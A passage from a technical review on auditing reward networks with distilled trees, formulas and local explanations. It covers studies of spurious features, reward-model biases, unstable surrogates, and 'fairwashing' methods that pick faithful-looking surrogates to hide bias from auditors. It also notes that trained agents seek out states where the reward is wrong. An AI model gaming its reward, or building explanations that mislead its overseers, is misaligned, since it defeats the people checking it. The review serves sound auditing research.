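A builder can check for missing inputs by fitting a second model to the surrogate's *residuals*, the differences *N* − *g* on each sampled state. The second model uses as many additional inputs as the builder can find and is tested on new states. If it can predict the residuals there, the surrogate has left something out. A reward network normally gives the same output each time for the same input, so the residuals contain no random noise, unlike errors in predicting human choices.

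The second model needs the surrogate's own inputs as well as the new ones. In the cup example, the residuals are close to 1 or −1 in ten states and close to 0 in the rest. The lamp and the cup together explain all of this variation, but the lamp alone explains only 4%, because it nearly duplicates what the tree already uses. An auditor who plotted the residuals against the lamp alone could easily dismiss the lamp.

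Residuals are no use when the two features never disagree in the sample, as in CoinRun, because the surrogate then makes no errors.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed a check for auditors who cannot query a model and have only a record of its scores. It also needs the real outcomes that the scores were meant to predict. It works as follows:

1. Fit a readable model to the scores. They used an additive model with some terms for pairs of inputs.
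2. Fit a second model of the same type, on the same inputs, to the outcomes.
3. Compare the two models' curves for each input.
4. Test whether the two models' errors are positively correlated.

The last step detects missing inputs. If the original model used an input the auditor doesn't have, and that input helps to predict the outcome, both readable models will tend to make errors on the same cases.

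They first applied the method to scores whose workings they knew. One was a published formula that New York police could use to predict whether a person they stopped had a weapon, with weights of 3, 1 and 1 on three circumstances. The readable model recovered these weights and gave 0 to every other input. Another was the Chicago police's risk score. The police had released 16 inputs and said that the score used only eight. The readable model gave no importance to the other eight, although they helped predict the outcomes. Distillation can therefore show which features a score uses, at least when the auditor has all the inputs and they are not too closely correlated.

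The errors had a correlation between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS, the score that courts use to predict reoffending, and close to zero for the other three scores. Every model fitted to COMPAS, including complex ones, had a typical error of at least about 2 points on the score's scale of 1 to 10. Cutting the training data to 1,000 people raised the error only from 2.0 to 2.1. Tan and colleagues conclude that the data probably lack inputs that COMPAS uses, and that this matters more than sample size.

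For a reward network, human judgements could serve as the outcome. But the check only detects missing inputs that help predict the outcome, and a spurious feature often doesn't improve the prediction once the legitimate one is available. In the cup example, the cup alone perfectly predicts what people want, so the outcome model makes no errors that could correlate with the tree's errors. The check would therefore find no missing input, although the network's reward depends entirely on one.

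Tan and colleagues recommend including suspect inputs, such as race, even when a model's owner says that the model doesn't use them. A flat curve for such an input is good evidence that the scores don't depend on it, but a curve that isn't flat is harder to interpret because the input may be a proxy for something missing from the data.

### Breaking the correlation

An auditor who can query the network can create inputs on which the two features disagree. In the cup example, a few states with the lamp on and the shelf empty would show which one the network relies on. On a test set where the cup and the lamp disagree half the time, the tree's agreement with the network falls from 99% to 50%.

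This is easy if the auditor already suspects the lamp. Otherwise, the auditor can shuffle one input at a time among the sampled states and record how often each model's output changes. Shuffling the lamp changes the network's output in about half the states and never changes the tree's, while shuffling the cup does the reverse. For images, the auditor can blur one patch at a time, as Michaud and colleagues did with the Atari games.

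Shuffling a feature's values can produce impossible states, where the network's output may be arbitrary. It can also miss a feature that appears twice. If the network outputs 1 when either the lamp or its reflection in a window is bright, removing one usually doesn't change the output.

Refitting the tree on the states reached by an agent trained on the tree would probably not reveal that the network relies on the lamp, because this agent puts cups on the shelf, and the tree and the network agree in those states. An agent trained on the network would light the lamp without putting a cup on the shelf.

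### Signals that nobody thought to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations reveal a spurious feature that the reader doesn't know about. They studied image classifiers and used explanations other than surrogates, so the results apply only loosely to reward trees and formulas.

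They planted a signal in the training images for one class, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of the youngest patients. For other models, the signal was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other images moved the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. They then tried three kinds of explanation: maps of important pixels, importance scores for named concepts, and lists of the most influential training images.

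The maps and the concept scores worked fairly well for the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew the signal and tested for it. On tagged hand X-rays, the pixel maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to a map that marked only the tag, where identical images score 1. The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. When they examined only images without the signal, as someone unaware of it would, none of the methods reliably revealed the fault. The pixel maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not depend on it, which would be a false alarm.

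They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who weren't warned about spurious signals gave a faulty model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none. Among people who were warned, only those who saw the concept scores rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown spurious signals. It proposes a score for comparing any kind of explanation on this task. Adebayo and colleagues tested for unknown signals by comparing explanations of a faulty model with those of a sound one, but an auditor with a single reward network has no sound model for this comparison.

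Tan and colleagues consider it a key advantage of readable surrogates that the auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to look for. This is true of any feature that is among the surrogate's inputs and varies independently enough in the sample. But the choice of inputs limits what the surrogate can reveal.

### How much of a chatbot's reward named features explain

This limit is especially tight for text, which has no ready-made inputs. *Poolwise* (2026) measured how well the five ratings in HelpSteer2, the data set behind Min Li's trees, could explain the scores of several reward models. Among responses to the same prompt, the ratings accounted for 31% to 42% of the variance in scores, depending on the reward model.

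*Poolwise* also fitted four types of model, including boosted trees and a small neural network, to numerical encodings of each response. These models explained 7% to 35% of the variance in the scores on new prompts. Their inputs described only the response, so the models had no direct information about how well it answered the question. Some of the unexplained variance may therefore come from features that people want the reward to depend on, such as relevance.

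Newer methods find the features automatically instead of starting from a list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the encodings of two responses. About four of its 32 features were active for any pair. A language model then described each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a weighted sum of the features predicted which response people had chosen.

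Predictions were measured by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Averaged over the data sets, the sparse features scored 0.672 and an ordinary reward model 0.766, so a few readable features captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. They captured 84% of the improvement from the full encodings. Adding more features made the descriptions more repetitive and hardly improved the predictions. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which uses a similar method on six data sets, finds that 5 to 10 written concepts account for much of what the encodings can predict.

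This kind of search can find features that a fixed list would probably omit. On LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, answers that refused the request won 31 percentage points less often, after controlling for length. Using headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points.

However, Movva and colleagues predict human choices, so their figures measure accuracy, not fidelity to the reward model. A surrogate and a reward model could predict the same choices from different features. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because the encodings are unlikely to capture correctness. A surrogate built from these features could not show whether a reward model's scores depended on correctness. They add that the features correlate with people's choices but may not cause them.

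Other researchers look for features inside the reward model. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, starts from the fact that a typical reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final layer. Because each earlier component adds its own output to those numbers, the score divides exactly into one contribution per component, plus a constant. With a sparse autoencoder, the score divides approximately into one contribution per feature:

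$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature *i*, $d_i$ is the direction the feature adds to the final layer, and *w* contains the reward model's weights.

Nadaf then tested whether the components with large contributions also had large effects on the score. For about 695 pairs of responses per model, Nadaf swapped each component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response and measured the change in score. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for another, so a large contribution did not indicate a large effect.

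An exact sum can mislead like this because later components respond to earlier ones. Suppose a score is *a* + *b*, and the second component computes *b* = 2 − *a*. If *a* is 5, then *b* is −3 and the score is 2. The first component makes the only positive contribution, but setting it to 0 changes *b* to 2 and leaves the score at 2. The correlations are for whole components, so they don't measure how well the sum over sparse features would do on the same test.

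There may also be too many sparse features to interpret. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compared average feature activity between two classes of example and found small differences of about 0.1, spread across many features. Two of the most distinctive features were interpretable, but one of them also responded to common function words. The paper doesn't claim that either feature causes the behaviour it is associated with.

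Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, directly measured biases in five high-quality reward models. They found that earlier work had not eliminated biases related to length, flattery and overconfidence, and they found others related to answer order and the writing styles of particular language models. A linear adjustment to the model reduced some of these biases but not others. A weighted sum of features would probably also describe the remaining ones badly.

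He and colleagues come closest to testing for replacement in chatbot reward models. After training, their written explanations correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred between 82% and 92% of the time. But only 38% to 48% of the explanations held up both when the researchers edited the described behaviour into a response and when they edited it out. The rest named something that accompanied higher scores but did not reliably produce them. Some of these failures may come from the edits, since it is hard to change one thing in a text without changing others.

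Some of the explanations that passed were very specific. From 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, He and colleagues identified six habits that could raise a score without improving the answer. These included repeating the user's own details back to them, adding precise ranges of uncertainty, and small changes in wording, such as "should expect" instead of "can expect". A tree that tests only the five HelpSteer2 ratings has no input for any of these.

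## Are local explanations more faithful than global ones?

The explanations that He and colleagues trained a language model to write are *local*, because each describes a single pair of responses. A tree fitted to all the sampled states is *global*, because a reader can apply it to any state. A local explanation usually matches the network more closely where it applies, since almost any network is close to linear over a small enough region. But it gives no information about the network elsewhere, and an agent in training may soon leave the states an auditor picked.

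### Fitting a surrogate around one state

The best-known local method is LIME, which Russell and Santos tried on a reward function. To explain a reward at state $s_0$, the builder makes many altered copies $s_i$ of that state, queries the network on each, and picks the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_i w_i\,\big(N(s_i) - g(s_i)\big)^2 + \lambda k \qquad w_i = e^{-d(s_i,\,s_0)^2/\sigma^2}$$

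Here *d* is the distance from the original state, *k* is the number of inputs that *g* uses, and λ sets the penalty for each input. The width σ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, a copy has a weight of 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.0001 at distance 3.

Suppose a CartPole network's reward falls steadily from 1 for an upright pole to 0 at a tilt of 24° on either side. The angle is positive when the pole leans right. An auditor uses σ = 0.3° and asks about two states that are 2° apart:

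| State | Local surrogate | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pole 1° to the left | 1 + angle/24 | Leaning further right raises the reward |
| Pole 1° to the right | 1 − angle/24 | Leaning further right lowers the reward |

The two explanations are opposites, and both are correct. An auditor who saw only the first might conclude that the network rewards a pole for falling to the right.

Global surrogates make larger errors here. The best straight line over all angles from −24° to 24° is flat at 0.5 and wrong by up to 0.5. A three-leaf tree that gives 0.75 within 12° of upright and 0.25 outside is wrong by up to 0.25, but readers can see from it that the network favours an upright pole.

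The choice of σ also changes the explanation. With σ = 3°, the copies of the right-leaning state include many left-leaning poles, and the fitted slope is only about a third as steep. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) adds that small changes in the altered copies can produce drastically different lines. Saliency maps, such as the one that gave Michaud and colleagues their first clue, are also local.

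### Comparing two short paths

A single state gives little idea of which behaviour a reward encourages. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) therefore explains a reward network with pairs of short paths. The method takes a run by an agent trained on the network, picks a state in it, and generates a different series of actions from there. The reader sees both paths and the average reward the network gives to each. For example, if a car averages 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the reader can guess that the network penalises swerving.

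There are many possible pairs of paths, so the search for good ones uses six criteria. The two paths should be similar, short and realistic, but their rewards should differ a lot. They should start in a state where the agent strongly prefers some actions over others, and the pair should differ from those already shown.

They tested this on one reward network, learned from demonstrations in a small grid world where the agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people from a burning building and can use a fire extinguisher. They trained a small neural network to stand in for human readers of the explanations. It received 800 explanations, described by 46 hand-made features such as the number of people saved, and learned to predict the average reward of each path in a pair and the difference between the two. They then compared its predictions with the reward network's outputs on 600 new pairs.

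The correlation was at most 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. Explanations from the most thorough search gave the best results, and randomly generated pairs did much worse. The stand-in reader therefore learned something general about the reward but missed most of it. Wehner and colleagues suggest that it had too few examples, that the features lost information, or that the explanations covered too few situations. The reward network was also noisy, often giving different rewards in apparently similar situations.

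The stand-in reader is itself a global surrogate, since it predicts the reward of any path. Its sample is whatever the search selects, and the search tended to select moments when rewards fluctuated more. These came early in a run, so the two search methods chose starting points around step 21 on average, compared with step 43 for random pairs. With the simpler search method, the criterion for showing something new had little influence, and the chosen pair outscored only 37% of the other candidates on it on average.

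Because both paths start in the same state, potential shaping affects the comparison mainly through the states where they end. The paths from the best search averaged fewer than three steps, so shaping could account for much of the difference in reward between the two. Wehner and colleagues did not test the explanations on people. They expect the method to struggle in large environments because a manageable number of pairs can cover only a small part of them.

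### Editing a chatbot's response

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to text. The method starts with two responses to a prompt and the reward model's preference between them. GPT-4o then writes 15 edited versions of each response, one for each attribute on a fixed list that includes helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. It finds the words relevant to the attribute, then edits around them to make the preferred response worse or the rejected one better. If an edit reverses the preference, the attribute probably mattered to the reward model's original choice.

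They tested the method on three small reward models, with 150 comparisons from each of three data sets. These are the shares of comparisons in which at least one edit to each response reversed the preference:

| Data set | Edits by attribute | Best alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69% | 26% |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 | 33% | 4% |

HelpSteer2 responses are much longer, at about 800 words, and Jiang and colleagues used only pairs in which one response had higher ratings on all five qualities. A small edit to the worse response probably can't close that gap. For two thirds of these pairs, at least one side of the explanation is missing.

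The method can reveal differences between models that prefer the same response. Two of the reward models preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number's owner. Five kinds of edit to this response reversed the first model's preference, including edits that made the response less relevant or less assertive. Only edits to its sensitivity or informativeness reversed the second model's preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its preference. But in an example about betting on dog fights, the second model gave a refusal a higher reward after an edit made it disrespectful to the user.

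To get a global picture, they drew 500 comparisons from each data set and counted how often each attribute reversed a preference. The model trained on harmlessness data was most sensitive to attributes such as harmlessness and avoiding the question, which supports the method. They then presented the comparisons whose attribute rankings best matched the overall ranking as typical examples.

These counts depend on the sample as well as the model. An edit that lowers the reward by one point reverses a preference if the responses were half a point apart, but not if they were five points apart. Jiang and colleagues note that the attribute rankings also varied between data sets. They kept only comparisons on which all three models agreed, which makes the models easier to compare but leaves out the cases where they differ most visibly. A typical example also can't show an auditor rare behaviour,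 because the selection favours comparisons that resemble the average.

He and colleagues adapted this method as a baseline for their own. Between 19% and 23% of its explanations passed their two-way editing test, about half the share for their own trained explainer. The fixed list may explain part of the difference because it limited the baseline to broad attributes.

He and colleagues also combined local explanations into a global account of one reward model. They explained 100 pairs of responses, grouped similar explanations, and had a language model merge the groups and remove any that were too specific to a task. This left 15 general statements. According to one, the model favours plain answers with little unnecessary commentary. According to another, it favours answers that add background and wider implications, and according to a third, it sometimes favours long explanations with little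 new information. All three could be true for different prompts, like the two CartPole explanations, but the list has no rule for when each applies. He and colleagues didn't measure how well the 15 statements together predict the model's scores.

### One tree for each region

A builder can also fit a few surrogates, each covering a large region. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) does this for classifiers, including some that predict treatment in intensive care. Doctors helped choose the regions, such as patients at different levels of risk. The researchers fitted a tree to the network in each region during training, rather than distilling a finished network, and penalised the network when the most complex region needed a tree with long paths. An earlier version penalised the sum over all regions, and the network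 then learned a trivial rule in some regions while staying complicated in others.

On six data sets, the trees and networks made the same prediction for 88% to 91% of examples. On an artificial task with five regions, these networks classified 93% of new points correctly, compared with 85% for networks trained to resemble a single tree. An intensive-care doctor recognised types of patient in the trees and suggested further regions.

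An ordinary reward network isn't trained this way, so its regional trees would probably match it less well. Together, regional trees amount to one large tree whose first tests pick the region. That tree can have many leaves, but a reader who cares about one kind of patient needs only a small part of it. The regions have to make sense to people, and Wu and colleagues don't require them to cover every possible input. That is reasonable for hospital patients, but an agent may end up in a state that fits none of the regions.

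Mern and colleagues choose the region by simulation. To explain a policy's plan from the current state, they simulate the policy many times and group the runs by the action the policy takes at each step. This produces a tree of likely future actions with their probabilities. The tree includes only states that the policy can reach from the current one, whereas LIME also fits altered copies of the input that may never occur.

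One test used a simulated epidemic in which the policy decides where to start vaccination programmes. The network scored −149.8 on average and the surrogate trees scored −152.2, a loss of 1.6%, compared with 23% for a LIME surrogate. The trees' result depended partly on the network, which still chose among the actions in the tree at each step.

The same approach could be used for rewards by running the agent forward from a state, querying the reward network along the way, and fitting a small tree to the results. This tree would be accurate in the states the current agent is likely to reach. But training changes the agent, so the tree may not cover the states that a later version reaches.

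### Choosing states before knowing where the agent will go

Local explanations can reveal incentives that a global surrogate leaves out. In the earlier example of a robot's speed, the tree gave the same reward to every speed above 1.5 metres per second. A line fitted to the network near 1.8 metres per second would have a slope of 0.75, which would show the auditor that going faster still increases the reward.

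This works because the incentive begins at speeds the auditor already has data on. But a fault confined to a few states may leave no trace elsewhere. If the network gives a wrongly high reward in one state out of 1,000, an auditor who picks states at random needs about 3,000 explanations for a 95% chance of finding it. An agent trained on the network is far more likely to find it.

The auditor could train an agent on the network and then explain the network's rewards in the states the agent reaches, much as Wehner and colleagues did. This would reveal the faults that this agent exploits, but one of the main reasons to inspect a reward network is to find faults before training. A different agent or starting point may also reach different states, as in Kalra and Brown's CartPole test.

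Accurate local explanations can also miss why an agent moves from one region to another. Suppose a robot can work in a kitchen or a storeroom. In the kitchen, the network's reward rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as the robot washes more plates. In the storeroom, it falls from 5 to 4 as the robot drops more boxes. Local explanations would show that washing plates is good and dropping boxes is bad, and neither would reveal a problem. But the agent would leave the kitchen for the storeroom, where even the clumsiest behaviour earns 4. An auditor would have to compare the size of the rewards across the two explanations to notice this.

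Local explanations are therefore safer for understanding a particular decision, such as why the network preferred one answer to another, but not for predicting what an agent will do after training.

### What a set of local explanations would have to cover

A set of local explanations could support a claim about the whole network if it met four conditions:

- Each explanation comes with the region where it holds and the largest error there.
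- The regions together include every state that an agent could reach.
- Each explanation gives the size of the reward as well as how it changes.
- A reader can work out which explanation applies to a new state.

A set of local explanations that meets these conditions is a global surrogate made of many pieces, so it has the same problem with size. If each of CartPole's four inputs needs ten intervals, there are 10,000 regions to explain.

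A weaker claim takes much less work to support. Suppose an auditor draws 300 states at random from one agent's runs, explains each, and finds that every explanation is accurate. The auditor can then be about 95% confident that the method would fail in fewer than 1% of that agent's states. This result does not extend to another agent, or to the same agent after more training.

The number of regions needed for accurate local explanations can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the classifier puts the middle one in a different class from the other two. They prove that any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in its region or has a region containing at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the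 data, where *d* is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, that fraction is 1/19,683. The outer sphere holds a third of the data, so covering it with explanations that are each wrong for less than a sixth of their region's data takes at least 6,561 of them.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also study an auditor who sees only a sample of inputs with the model's outputs and explanations. The auditor can check an explanation only against points that fall inside its region, so the amount of data needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest region. Someone who can query a reward network avoids this problem because they can generate as many inputs as they need inside each region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also think greater access to the model is the only way forward. A person would still have to read thousands of explanations or trust a program to summarise them.

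*XAudit* (2022) also reports pessimistic worst-case results, but in its experiments explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed. However, it leaves approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, and nearly all surrogates of reward networks are approximate.

An auditor can realistically test every input when there are few possible inputs. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) ranks single tokens as answers to a question that asks for one word, and finds large differences among ten reward models, even between models from the same developer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an auditor could score every one-token answer to a prompt with 100,000 queries, but would need 10 billion to score every two-token answer.

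## Does reading the surrogate mislead people?

People usually read a distilled tree to learn something about the network, such as whether it rewards helpfulness or ignores length. A tree with a high fidelity score can still lead them to the wrong conclusion. Many different trees may match the network about equally well, and a reader normally sees only one.

### The same score, a different tree

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how much a distilled tree changes when it is built from a new sample. For each of eight data sets they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They kept the forest fixed and distilled it 100 times into a six-layer tree, using fresh inputs each time. All 100 trees were different on five of the data sets, and there were 70, 93 and 99 different trees on the other three. Each tree still agreed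 with its forest on roughly 80% of predictions, so a reader could not tell from that score that another sample would have produced a different tree.

That count is strict, because it treats a tree as new if a single threshold moves. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, ignored thresholds and compared only which input each split used. They distilled a forest that predicts whether a breast lump is malignant into trees of depth 3, again 100 times, with 1,000 samples each. The most common tree appeared 44% of the time, and another 20% of the trees differed from it only in the age bracket of one test, which hardly matters. But at least 27% began with the lump's margin instead of its shape, and a doctor might well read those as a different diagnosis. On a second data set, which describes cell nuclei, the most common tree appeared only 11% of the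 time. Formulas were more stable, and the most common one appeared in 66% of runs on the first data set and 48% on the second. However, the search allowed only addition and multiplication, and the comparison ignored the constants.

Instability comes from near-ties. The trees for the cell nuclei split mainly on radius, perimeter and area, which all measure size. If two candidate splits differ in average error by *d*, and the difference between their errors on single inputs has a standard deviation σ, the 2022 paper estimates the sample needed for a repeat to pick the same split as

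$$n > \frac{2 z^2 \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where *z* is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With *d* = 0.001 and σ = 0.1, that is about 54,000 inputs. With only 1,000 inputs, the worse split would win about 38% of the time. Halving the gap quadruples the sample.

The methods in both papers therefore keep drawing samples until the best candidate is clearly ahead. In the 2018 experiments, which used up to 500,000 samples per split, the most common six-layer tree appeared between 13 and 86 times out of 100, depending on the data set. In the 2022 experiments, sampling with a cap of 100,000 raised the frequency of the most common depth-3 tree to 100% and 94%, but it did not improve stability at depth 7 on the cell data.

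A reward network could label that many states with little compute, and near-ties between inputs should cause the same trouble when a tree predicts rewards instead of classes. But a stable tree doesn't necessarily describe the network better. A huge sample determines which of two nearly equal splits is slightly better, and the reader never sees the other. Showing both would be more informative, since inputs that swap places from one refit to the next are the ones the sample can barely tell apart. Both papers also kept the forest fixed, and retraining the reward network on the same preferences may add further variation.

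One partial remedy is to check whether a surrogate uses the same inputs as the network, as well as whether its predictions match. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of simplifying a forest on 11 simulations and 67 real data sets. The methods that best matched the forest's predictions were not always the ones that used the same variables. In the classification simulations, selecting the forest's most typical tree matched its variables most closely. A reward network contains no trees, so someone building a surrogate would have to estimate which inputs the network uses, for example by shuffling them one at a time.

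### Explanations that hide race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a faithful explanation can make people trust a bad model. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should and should not use when deciding who gets bail. The students were clearest that it should exclude race and gender and include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a classifier that used race and gender and ignored jail time and failures to appear.

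Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
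| Explanation with the record but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Every student judged the same classifier, and the instructions warned that the explanations were only correlational. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but a gap between 10% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. Fidelity doesn't explain the gap either, since students put the least trust in the most faithful of the three explanations.

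Lakkaraju and Bastani also work out when such an explanation must exist. Their argument uses three errors: that of the best readable explanation, that of the best model of any kind that copies the classifier without the forbidden inputs, and the extra error from making that copy readable, still without those inputs. There is then an explanation that leaves out the forbidden inputs and has an error of at most the first, plus twice the second, plus the third. If these are 1%, 2% and 0.5%, its fidelity is at least 94.5%. This requires only that the other inputs nearly determine the forbidden ones.

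The proof uses the fact that the error between two models can't exceed the sum of their errors against a third. Average absolute error between rewards has this property too, so the same proof works for reward networks. If a chatbot's reward network favours flattery, and other inputs can predict how flattering an answer is, there may be an accurate surrogate that leaves flattery out.

### Choosing the surrogate that looks best

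The students' misleading explanations came from researchers who set out to mislead. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated this for a company that wants an unfair model to look fair. Their program searches for rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules, that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement with the model} + \beta\times\text{unfairness} + \lambda\times\text{length}$$

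Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in how often they get the favourable prediction. The program returns 50 rule lists for each setting of β and λ. The researchers kept those that were at most half as unfair as the model, and chose the most faithful of them:

| Data set | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Rule list's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (men and women) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
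| Reoffending (by race) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The reoffending list disagrees with the model on a quarter of people, so anyone who checked its fidelity would be suspicious. The income list is more worrying because its fidelity is high, at 0.908, but it shows a gap between the two groups of 0.058 when the model's is 0.13. If the groups were the same size, changing the prediction for 3.6% of people would be enough to reduce the gap by that much, and the list disagrees with the model on 9.2%. A tool that ranks inputs by importance put gender second for the original income model and last for the rule list.

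Explaining decisions one at a time made the deception easier. The income data included 2,634 women whom the model had rejected and whose nearby records showed a clear gender gap. For each of them, the program found a completely fair rule list that gave the same answer as the model.

Detecting this is difficult. In the 2019 paper, the rule lists matched the model slightly less well on people outside the group they were fitted to, which might have helped an auditor catch them. But *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such surrogates do generalise to new people, and that a surrogate built for one model can also make another model look fair. It proposes calculating the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. If that range runs from nearly fair to very unfair, one fair-looking surrogate is weak evidence that the model is fair.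 *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a simpler version that needs no search program. A bank that favours one demographic group can tell a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have got them the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would have too.

An auditor with access to the model can do more than these papers assume, because they can find the inputs on which the surrogate and the model disagree. In the income example, they could measure fidelity separately for men and women and check whether the surrogate consistently errs in one direction for either group.

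### How much of this applies to reward networks

These experiments all used classifiers, not reward networks, and the models that people misjudged were biased in a way that law students recognise at once. The arithmetic carries over best to reward networks. A surrogate that rarely disagrees with the model can still omit a feature the model uses, and many surrogates score about the same, so whoever picks one decides what the reader sees.

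The motive to deceive is less common. An engineer who distils a reward network to find its faults gains nothing by hiding them. A company has more reason to hide them if it publishes the tree to show a regulator or its users what its chatbot is trained to do. But a well-meaning builder who gives the tree only inputs with sensible names does by accident much the same thing that Lakkaraju and Bastani did deliberately when they made their program prefer features that people consider relevant.

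The consequences may be worse for reward networks than for bail models. A biased bail model makes errors on whichever defendants come before the court, but an agent in training may seek out the 2% of states that the explanation got wrong.

Explanations don't always increase trust. In the study of dog-breed classifiers by Adebayo and colleagues, people who had not been warned about spurious signals rated a faulty model lower with an explanation than without one. The bail study suggests people react to which features appear, and most of the students gave race and gender as their reason. Readers of a reward tree may not have a similar list of features they consider forbidden.

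### What people get from reading a surrogate

Few studies have tested people on anything similar to a distilled reward. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared several ways of explaining a reward function. Stating the reward directly was effective regardless of its complexity. People understood rewards with more features less well and found them more work, which supports keeping a surrogate small. But the participants were learning about the agent's actual reward, so the experiment could not show whether an approximate one would mislead them.

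*ReShap* tested people on a surrogate of a policy rather than of a reward network. Fifty participants looked at states from the game Ms. Pac-Man, used a decision tree to work out which action the tree would choose, and rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The study counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's output, so someone could get every question right without knowing anything about where the tree and the network differ.

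Several details make the result even harder to apply. The tree's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, so a participant can follow "feature 13 is above 0.81" without learning what the agent responds to. The published trees stop at depth three for legibility, but the fidelity and return figures are for the full trees, so a reader would wrongly attribute those figures to the small tree. The four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the published tree tests feature 13 first, so it is unclear which tree the participants used.

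A better test for reward surrogates would ask people to predict the *network's* reward in new states, including states where the surrogate is wrong. It could also show them two behaviours and ask which one an agent trained on the network would learn. Comparing their answers with those of people who saw no surrogate, or only some sample scores, would show whether reading the surrogate helped. No study appears to have tested people this way with a tree or formula distilled from a reward network.

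### Finding a fault and certifying that there is none

The best reply to these concerns is that readers can treat the surrogate as a source of guesses and test each one on the network. For example, Min Li's tree for the small Llama judge had verbosity at the top. A reader who suspects that the judge favors long answers can pad some answers with empty sentences and see whether its choices change. This test takes only a few queries, and its result doesn't depend on how faithful the tree is.

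Instability across refits even helps reveal suspicious inputs. If a split on such an input appears in only 5% of refitted trees, a reader of one tree will probably miss it, but 100 refits have a 99.4% chance of including it at least once.

Lakkaraju and Bastani found a little evidence that asking questions helps people avoid being misled. Six further students explored different explanations of the bail classifier interactively, including how it treated defendants of different races and genders, and only one trusted the classifier. But the sample was very small, and these students already knew what to ask about.

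Rudin's objection that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere has much less force against this use, but it applies fully when the reader finds nothing suspicious. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the proxy fidelity problem in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They are writing about mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, where researchers often replace part of a language model with a more readable proxy. Two networks can give the same output by different methods, so if researchers find no mechanism for deception in the proxy, the original may still have one. A distilled reward tree gives weaker evidence about the network than these proxies do, because the builder fits it only to the network's outputs and it has no internal steps to compare with the network's.

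A harmless-looking tree should reassure a reader only a little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a reward network has a serious fault. Suppose also that a faulty network produces a harmless-looking tree 60% of the time, and a sound network 95% of the time. After reading a harmless-looking tree, the auditor should still put the chance of a fault at 21%. If the developer fitted many trees and published the most reassuring one, the chance stays at about 30%, because almost any network would have produced a harmless-looking tree. If the auditor has reproduced a fault on the network itself, that fault is certain, however the tree was chosen.

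A surrogate can in principle be used to show that a network lacks a fault, but this requires a limit on the surrogate's largest error, which a fidelity score does not provide. For the robot that puts cups on a shelf, if someone proved that a tree is within 0.05 of the network in *every* state, and the tree never gives more than 0.1 when the shelf is empty, then the network never gives more than 0.15 there, whatever the state of the lamp.

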